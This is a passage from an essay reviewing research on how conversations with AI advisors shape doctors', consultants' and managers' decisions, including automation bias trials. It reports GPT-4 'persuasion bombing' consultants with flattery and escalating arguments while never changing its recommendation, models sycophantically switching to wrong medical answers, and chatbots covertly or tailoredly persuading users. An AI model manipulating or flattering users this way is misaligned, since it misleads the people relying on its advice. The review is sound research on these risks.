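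In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which noticing a program's mistakes would help people outperform it. They trained the program to predict bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, but gave it so little data that it made odd errors, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. The 42 participants, whose jobs all involved making decisions, practised on 16 cases and learned after each one how far off they and the program had been. Half could ask a chatbot about the program's graphs, and the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups then made predictions without help.

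The participants beat the program, missing the true number of rentals by 99 on average, compared with 121. The chatbot made no difference. Its users missed by 101 and the others by 98, and the two groups recognised 34% and 31% of the program's weak spots, against 17% for guessing. These results are preliminary and come from a small sample, and people made only modest use of the help. The experiment also measured what participants had learned from the chatbot earlier, whereas the doctor with the chest-pain patient could ask questions while she was deciding.

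A chatbot can also ask the questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people review plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan followed their answers. Everyone saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by having the lock arrive in two weeks. Participants could catch these errors by comparing the plan with a list of requirements on the same screen.

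People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and 76% of the correct ones, compared with 61%. The gap between the two acceptance rates was similar in both groups, so people who had answered questions were about as good at telling correct plans from faulty ones but more willing to accept either. Some of the extra acceptance was a real benefit, because the plans suited their preferences better and fewer people asked for changes on those grounds.

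People most often missed errors in the parts of the plan the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with an error there, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make the topic feel settled, or that people may look less closely at text that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants who answered questions didn't trust the chatbot more in general, but they felt better understood and saw less need to double-check.

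This complicates the obvious remedy of having the model in the chest-pain case ask exactly when the pain began. The doctor might answer from memory, see her answer repeated in the advice, and feel less need to open the nurse's notes. A model that asked her to copy the time from the notes would be safer.

### Conversations that helped

Other experiments have found that talking improves people's judgement. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), participants had to choose which of three AI models would be most accurate on new data. All three gave identical answers to the examples, so participants could choose well only by understanding the explanations of how each model had reached its answers. They understood and used the explanations better after a free-form conversation with what appeared to be an AI system but was actually human experts writing the replies.

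*Conversational Explanations* (2025) used a real AI system, EMCEE, for a similar task. People who talked to EMCEE improved more than people who talked to LLaVA-1.5, another AI model, and more than people who only got extra time with the explanations. The extra-time comparison matters because people in conversations usually spend longer on the task, which alone might help them.

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) examines graduate admissions, which are closer to the kind of decision a manager makes. Its system identifies where its assessment of an applicant differs from the user's, discusses those points, and can change its suggestion. An exploratory study suggested that this could make decisions more accurate and help people rely on the system more appropriately.

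Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system's decisions on credit card limits. When an explanation didn't contain what they wanted to know, they often made up an answer without realising it. For instance, they mistook a graph of how changing one fact would change the prediction for evidence of how important that fact was. Neither a dashboard nor an ordinary explanatory chatbot reliably corrected these misreadings. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation can't support the user's conclusion, explains why, and offers an explanation that can answer the question. In a test with 316 people, this chatbot made users significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

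The successful systems were mostly built to bring out a disagreement or a misunderstanding, while an ordinary chatbot answers whatever the user asks. This difference could explain much of the conflict between the studies, though they also measured different things. Understanding an explanation is useful, but a person who understands it may still accept wrong advice. The broader literature is also mixed: Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, note that conversations can improve reliance compared with fixed explanations but can also lead people to over-rely on an AI system when it is wrong.

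If the design of the conversation decides whether questions help, that strengthens the case for holding the maker partly responsible.

### How many errors questioning catches

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested free conversation with a language model acting as the advisor. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they received tips on how to cross-examine it.

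Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% if they had copied the model's direct answers. But they showed some discernment, because they moved towards the model's direct answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 40 of the 72, they had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information by asking questions, so questioning exposed roughly one in five of the model's errors. In another 20, the model gave a different answer during the conversation. But the overall accuracy implies that participants also got about 100 of the other 576 cases wrong, even though the model's direct answer was right, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

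Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they started talking. They did better than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly more than the others' did. A doctor could easily try this by asking a model for the best case for keeping a patient in hospital and the best case for sending him home.

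Checking an answer outside the conversation can also fail. In a second experiment, people spent about 20 minutes searching the web to verify an AI system's answer and became more confident in it even when it was wrong. A search can turn up plenty of material that fits a wrong answer.

### Why conversations that end in mistakes are longer

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, in which people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Users took an average of 4.52 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong answer. The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.61 turns compared with 5.80.

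Hard questions may take more turns and also produce more wrong answers, so the data don't establish that long conversations mislead people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people answer 100 easy questions in three turns each and get 90 right, and answer 100 hard questions in six turns each and get 60 right. The right answers then took an average of 4.2 turns and the wrong ones 5.4, a gap close to the one in the original data. The extra turns could even have raised the number of right answers to the hard questions from 40 to 60, and the wrong answers would still have come from longer conversations on average.

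Recchia and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and turned to the model mainly when they were unsure. In a reading task from the same research, the number of turns had no clear link to accuracy. Measuring the effect of extra turns would require randomly assigning people to short or long conversations about the same questions.

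The same problem affects a study of over-reliance on chatbots. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people whose chatbot gave answers with planted errors. People who over-relied heavily often copied whole passages, but some also hesitated and asked follow-up questions before accepting the error. People who over-relied less tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. The doctor's messages about the grey face look like the hesitant pattern.

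### Whether the reasons make a difference

A conversation differs from a score partly because it includes reasons, and following advice for a reason seems better than following it blindly. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether reasons change what people decide. The 1,269 participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one person, either with an argument or without one. They were then asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others.

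Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 70% approved of pushing the stranger when the advice in favour came with reasons, and 77% when it didn't. When the advice was against pushing, the figures were 27% with reasons and 23% without. Neither difference was significant, and the pattern was the same when the researchers attributed the advice to a "moral advisor". Reasons did seem to make people find the advice more plausible. Those who followed ChatGPT rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without.

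Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that lets them escape it, and justify their choice afterwards. If doctors are similar, one who can repeat a model's reasons may have deferred to the model as much as one who saw only a score. But participants in the study read a single exchange and couldn't reply, the ChatGPT answers dated from 2022, and the dilemma had no correct answer.

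### How the advice changes over several turns

All of this assumes that the advice is equally good in both formats, but a language model may give worse advice in a conversation. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions. In the ordinary version, a model saw all the options at once. In the conversational version, it first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers then offered the remaining wrong answers one at a time, each time asking the model to keep its answer or switch. A single switch to a wrong answer counted as failure.

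On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, models' average accuracy fell from 57.4% when they saw all the options at once to 41.0% in conversation. It fell by similar amounts on two other sets of questions. Guo and colleagues call this the "conversation tax". It arises because the risk of accepting a wrong suggestion adds up, so a model that resists each one 90% of the time has a 73% chance of resisting three in a row.

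The models differed widely. GPT-5.2, the strongest, lost between 0.8 and 2.5 percentage points, while Qwen 3 32B fell from 70.2% to 5.9% on the licensing questions. The problem may be much smaller in the best current models, at least when they start with the right answer.

The models were less able to keep rejecting every suggestion. In another test, the researchers removed the right answer, so a model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept to it. GPT-5.2 did so to the end in 69.5% of the licensing questions, but in only 49.0% of a set of difficult real cases. Guo and colleagues report this as a drop of 21 to 35 points across the three sets of questions, but the size is doubtful because the baselines they list are identical, model by model, to those for ordinary accuracy. The final rates are still worrying for a doctor who suggests one wrong diagnosis after another.

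The researchers also measured how often models that had chosen "none of the above" then accepted a right or a wrong suggestion. On the difficult cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of right suggestions and 20.1% of wrong ones. If it accepts a doctor's suggestion, the odds that she is right therefore increase by a factor of about 4.6. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.2% of each, so its agreement would not change those odds. Guo and colleagues suspect that such models have learned in training to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy.

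In these scripted exchanges, the models gave only a letter and could not reason in writing. The exchanges also test a different failure from the one in the chest-pain case. There, the doctor never proposed another diagnosis and the model held firmly to an answer based on a wrong fact, so a model that never gave way would have made the same mistake.

A doctor can avoid some of these problems by listing in one message every diagnosis she is considering, or by starting a new conversation and asking again. Recchia and colleagues recommended that their participants start new conversations because the model tended not to contradict its earlier mistakes.

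## Trials of doctors using language models

The experiments that compared conversations with single outputs mostly tested members of the public. Anyone who holds a doctor responsible for the whole decision assumes that her years of training enable her to recognise and reject bad advice. Researchers can test this assumption by giving doctors wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Wrong suggestions without a conversation

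A 2023 experiment provides a baseline for tools that give a single output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

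| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They always saw a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of those 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without one.

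In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that it made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the figures don't measure how large the effect is in routine screening. That seems right, although the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because a radiologist whose software is wrong once in 200 images has less reason to stay suspicious of it.

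Experts are sometimes not swayed at all by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without software that sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the software and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions, though each group made only 30 readings per condition. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) showed clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. They tended to reject suggestions that contradicted their first impression, right or wrong. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

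The total harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial without planted errors, which covered 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. In 9.1% the help turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one, and in 0.6% the pathologist became less accurate. A hospital deciding whether to buy software should care most about figures like these. But someone judging one doctor after one mistake learns more from trials with planted errors, which show how hard it is to reject a wrong suggestion.

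### Trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Pakistan tested whether doctors follow wrong advice from a language model. They report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to phrase requests to them and how to evaluate their output. The doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult the usual reference works and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

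Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's public registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as subtle but ones trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

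Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

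The average probably understates the loss in the cases with errors. The second group also received three sound recommendations, so if the whole loss came from the three flawed ones, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

The doctors could ignore the advice, but it seems they couldn't question it, since the registration describes recommendations that the researchers supplied and mentions no exchange with the model. If doctors had been able to talk to the model, it might have corrected a planted error as soon as one of them challenged it. The trial is therefore evidence about reading a language model's output, and is closer to the mammogram study than to the chest-pain conversation.

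The trial has other limits. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, which is a high rate, and the written cases put no patient at risk. No group worked without a model, so we don't know whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A doctor who follows a model's bad recommendation may therefore be making the same mistake as one who follows a colleague's bad advice.

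### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that advises doctors while they are still talking to the patient. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the other 120, it ran unseen, and the doctors worked without any reference material.

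The assistant's advice depended on what the doctors had asked the patient and changed during the consultation. This made it more like a conversation than a fixed recommendation is, although the doctors didn't talk to the assistant.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The difference was smaller for the diagnosis they listed first (57% and 47.8%) and could have been due to chance.

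Running the assistant in the background makes possible a comparison that the Lahore trial lacked. A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. These are the unadjusted counts of how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion:

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor couldn't see it | Doctor could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
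| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors who saw no AI advice made the same mistakes 40% of the time, so over-reliance can't account for the whole 57%. The difference between the two rates, which is the sign of over-reliance, was 17 points after adjustment. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so the effect could be zero.

In the first row of the table, seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, almost the same as seeing a wrong one. These rough figures suggest that doctors gained from the assistant because it was right more often than wrong. If a larger trial confirms that right and wrong suggestions sway doctors about equally, it will be evidence against the idea that doctors filter out a model's errors.

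The assistant lengthened consultations by 10.7%, or about 35 seconds. It helped mostly in the hardest cases, and doctors did 7.7 points worse with it in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis, partly because they judged difficulty by how doctors did without the assistant. A case that went badly through bad luck would count as hard, and would tend to go better next time even if the assistant were useless. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, and at least one of them is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

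### Notes that showed no copying

A large trial with real patients found less evidence of doctors adopting a model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and history, then wrote the specialist a report listing possible diagnoses and recommended tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report.

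If the doctors had simply adopted its contents, their notes should have differed from notes on patients who hadn't used the chatbot. But an automated classifier did barely better than chance at telling the two kinds of notes apart, and the notes did not differ significantly on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

This is useful but limited evidence that doctors can read a model's suggestions without copying them. The researchers displayed the report on the patient's phone specifically to prevent copying. More than a quarter of the notes they compared with the chatbot's diagnoses were blank. The researchers planted no errors, and a test for general differences between two sets of notes could easily miss a few patients whose doctor followed a wrong suggestion. The chatbot also conversed with the patients, and the doctors read only a single output.

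The chatbot reduced the average consultation from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. Specialists in the trial saw about 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. The hospitals appear to have used at least some of the saved time to see more patients, though doctors could have spent it on checking.

### Whether a model helps doctors at all

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which fifty US doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model scored 92% by itself. Being able to converse freely with the model didn't give the doctors most of the benefit of its knowledge.

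Later results are more favourable, though not uniformly. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a follow-up trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. An analysis of many studies found that doctors with language models did better, on average, on several measures of diagnosis, but the results varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial. In September, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported on a trial in which Prof. Valmed, an EU-certified language model, saved doctors time on each case but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

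Even in successful trials, including the follow-up trial and the one in Madrid, doctors using a model did not clearly outperform the model alone. This challenges the view of the doctor as a safeguard, because she seems to introduce about as many errors as she removes. However, tests with written cases give the doctor and the model the same facts, so they leave out much of what she can contribute at the bedside, such as noticing that a patient looks grey.

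### Warning lights

The Lahore team also tested a way to make doctors more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a nudge, a cue that steers attention without restricting choices, made up of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each case.

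According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the traffic light was based on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from language models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange for anything in between.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the drop caused by flawed advice in the earlier trial, though the comparison is loose because the two trials had different participants and used different versions of ChatGPT. The plan for this trial excluded live conversation so that every doctor would see the same text.

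The extra ratings cost little, but the light adds another machine opinion for the doctor to defer to. Other models may more easily spot an error planted by researchers than one they all tend to make. In the chest-pain case, three models rating the advice to discharge would have used the same wrong time, and the light could well have been green. The overall score also doesn't show which of the two cues helped, or whether a red or orange light sometimes made doctors reject good advice.

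Explanations are a less promising remedy. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

### Deciding before asking

Kempt and Nagel wanted doctors to make their own diagnosis before consulting a system. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried this with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, doctors wrote down their answers to a case before seeing the model's, while in the other the model answered first. The system could then set out where the two diagnoses agreed and disagreed, criticise each one, and discuss the case with the doctors for as long as they liked.

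Doctors who answered before seeing the model's answer scored 75%, the baseline, and then 82% after seeing it. Some of that improvement may have come from a second look at the case. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. The model alone averaged 87%.

Doctors who committed to an answer before consulting the model scored 8.9 points lower than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. Committing first also added about 92 seconds per case among those who followed the instructions. On the same measure, consulting the model improved a doctor's first answer in 52 cases and made it worse in 12.

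A less obvious problem is that the doctor's answer influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, compared with 3% when it wasn't. The researchers had told it to disregard them. The title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates that such influence can help or harm. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should write down her diagnosis where the model can't see it, ask a neutral question, and then compare the answers.

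A third of the doctors who had committed to their own answers first sent the model nothing beyond the required case and answers, but all of them changed an answer after reading its response. So some doctors took a single response from the model even though the trial was designed for discussion. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial doesn't show whether committing first protects a doctor from wrong advice. Committing first does leave a record of what the doctor thought beforehand, which would help anyone trying to work out later what she contributed.

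### Training

It is still unclear how much training protects doctors. The first Lahore trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make them immune. But, as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether training helps. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 participants had training in AI.

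Practice may matter more than teaching, though the evidence is thin. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, among doctors who already used such models more than once a month, those with access to GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it. Access brought no gain among the rest. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero effect. A better test would randomly assign doctors to training and then give all of them some wrong advice, preferably in a live conversation.

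### What a duty to check can ask of a doctor

A duty to check advice is fair only if doctors can fulfil it. Telling them to stay critical is probably not enough, since the doctors in Lahore had practised evaluating a model's output and still did worse when it was wrong. But in 22 of the 51 Madrid consultations where the assistant displayed a wrong suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from it.

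How much checking we can reasonably expect of doctors depends on how difficult it is. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with mammograms and colonoscopies because the software marks a spot that the doctor can then look at. A language model gives a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If so, it is more reasonable to require specific checks than to require doctors to verify the model's whole argument. Doctors could, for example, write down a diagnosis before consulting the model and compare the facts typed into it with the patient's notes.

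The chest-pain case involves both kinds of check. The trials make it easier to understand why the doctor dropped her worry about the man's colour after a plausible answer, because many doctors would have done the same. They are a much weaker excuse for not reading the nurse's note, which would have taken a minute and wouldn't have required her to out-argue the model.

Holding doctors accountable may make them more careful. Dratsch told RSNA News, in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their decisions. This is an expert's opinion, not a result of the mammogram study, but it gives some support to the view that doctors should answer for their decisions.

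But careful checking takes time that only the hospital can provide. If committing first adds 92 seconds per case, a doctor who does it for 20 patients needs another half hour in her shift. A hospital that requires the check but fills that half hour with more patients shares the blame when a doctor skips it.

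## How conversation steers managers and other professionals

When a manager chooses between two good candidates for promotion, either choice may be defensible. A conversation with an AI advisor can therefore change her decision without making it demonstrably wrong. If the conversation itself swayed her, it is unclear whether the decision is still her own, even though nobody else made it.

### Consultants who tried to check GPT-4

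In a study at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers followed 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers. They logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the persuasive tactics in the responses. When the consultants questioned the recommendation, the model tended to argue harder for it, in three stages that the researchers call "persuasion bombing":

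1. It repeated its recommendation with a flood of supporting statistics and information.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered her and promised more effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion.
3. If she still had doubts, it combined a wider range of tactics, including claims about its own credibility, more argument and more rapport.

The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. In an appeal to credibility, the model could blame the user, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic included using precise-looking figures to compare the brands. To appeal to emotion, the model used "we" as if it and the user were partners, and wrote things like "You are correct in your assessment".

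A consultant could easily mistake that last sentence for a concession and assume that the model has taken her objection into account, when the recommendation has not changed.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that large amounts of unrequested data could lead users to override their own expert judgement. Other research suggests that the quantity of information does persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they produced more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length.

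### An old model and a task without a clear answer

Downes (2026) objects that the BCG study tested a model from 2023 and that its task may not have had a correct answer. Downes adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor's criticism. The possible lack of a correct answer is the more serious objection, because persistence is a fault only when the criticism is good. To show that GPT-4 defended its answers too much, the researchers would need to compare how often it yielded to good criticism and to bad criticism.

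Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong. But the evidence covers only what GPT-4 wrote, so it doesn't show how many consultants were persuaded to make a mistake. The consultants who objected three times may also have asked the hardest questions, which could explain some of the escalation.

The size of the study is a little unclear. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. If the 72 were the ones who tried to validate the answers, more than two-thirds of the group did not try to, and that may be the bigger problem. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) quoted BCG analysts on a GPT-4 experiment in which even participants who had read a warning about wrong answers did not challenge them.

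The evidence on persuasion bombing by newer models is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues show that recent systems persuade people better than expert humans do when that is their task. But in medical tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 usually accepted correct suggestions rather than simply defending its first answer. Makers should test each new model for persuasion bombing, and managers can't assume that the model they use behaves like GPT-4.

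### The same advice, fitted to the person

An advisor can also steer people by choosing which reasons to emphasise. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. They showed participants real data about each company without its name, along with an argument for investing and one against. Participants' first rankings included all six possible orders, so there was no obvious favourite. Participants then discussed the choice with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. GPT-5.4 presented its ranking as its own judgement, but the researchers had assigned it in advance, regardless of the participant's preference.

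The model matched its tone to the personality of half the participants. For half of all participants, chosen independently of the first half, it connected its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values. It might write that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The evidence and the sequence of arguments stayed the same, so the experiment measures conversational framing. This is the effect of how an exchange is phrased, ordered and personalised when the recommendation doesn't change.

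| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Noticed the tailoring (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |

Participants who got tailored arguments also moved further towards the model's ranking. But Rahman and colleagues detected no change in any of seven ratings of the AI, including intelligence, likeability and response quality. An employer that judged an advisor only by its managers' opinions of the AI would miss the effect. Matching the participant's tone had no reliable effect on decisions.

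The tailoring worked even though people noticed it and felt its influence. Those who had disagreed most with the model's ranking moved furthest towards it, even though they were less inclined to think it was right. Relative to how far away they had started, they moved about as much as the others. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones.

The choices were hypothetical, and unlike an ordinary advisor, the model had instructions to argue for its ranking through six scripted stages. Tailoring also seems to have had little effect on people's opinions of the companies. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each one, and during the conversation the model's first choice gained about 27 points relative to its last choice, with or without tailoring. The tailored arguments may mostly have changed choices that were already close. If so, they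 would matter much more to a manager choosing between two good candidates than to one with a single outstanding candidate.

In political research, by contrast, Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor letting people interact with the AI persuaded them much more than a single generic message. This may be because people hold their political opinions more firmly than their opinions of three unnamed companies. The political study also compared interacting with the AI to reading a generic message. The stock experiment can't show what a conversation adds to a plain recommendation, because all 240 investors had a conversation. It measured only what tailoring adds to one.

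### Executives and managers using ChatGPT

Two other studies tested managers. In one, published in 2025, about 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either discussed it with peers or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to peers. In the other study, managers using ChatGPT proposed more controlling solutions. An employee affected by such a solution might reasonably ask whether it reflected her manager's judgement or ChatGPT's.

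Neither study had a group that saw only a single output from ChatGPT, so the same advice on a printed page might have had the same effect. The forecasting experiment compared conversation with peers to conversation with ChatGPT. Peers may have done better because they brought several opinions to the discussion, including some doubts, while each ChatGPT user consulted one source. Every forecast also concerned the same company, so a sharp rise in its share price could have made the optimists look right.

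### Open and hidden persuasion

A maker or an employer could also give an advisor a hidden aim. An employer might instruct its chatbot to steer managers towards candidates who would accept lower pay. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion for longer than most experiments do. In the study, 3,160 registered voters used a chatbot built by the researchers for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject without arousing suspicion. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which their opinion was openly challenged.

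The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which favours it in this comparison. But even among people whose chatbot had had a chance to mention basic income within the last day, the covert effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

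Much of the difference came from a lack of opportunity. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did come up, the relevant sentences had a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A manager who asks an advisor whom to promote isn't protected in this way, because she raises the subject herself. A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to be positive about it or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations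 remained. A slanted advisor at work might have this kind of effect, though opinions about social media are very different from decisions about employees.

Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That reluctance might deter a company from covertly persuading paying customers, but a manager can't easily abandon a chatbot that her employer requires.

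### Is the decision still her own?

A decision doesn't stop being a person's own just because someone else changed her mind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If an advisor tells a manager that one candidate has already run a team of twelve, and she checks this and finds it important, her decision is at least as much her own as it was before.

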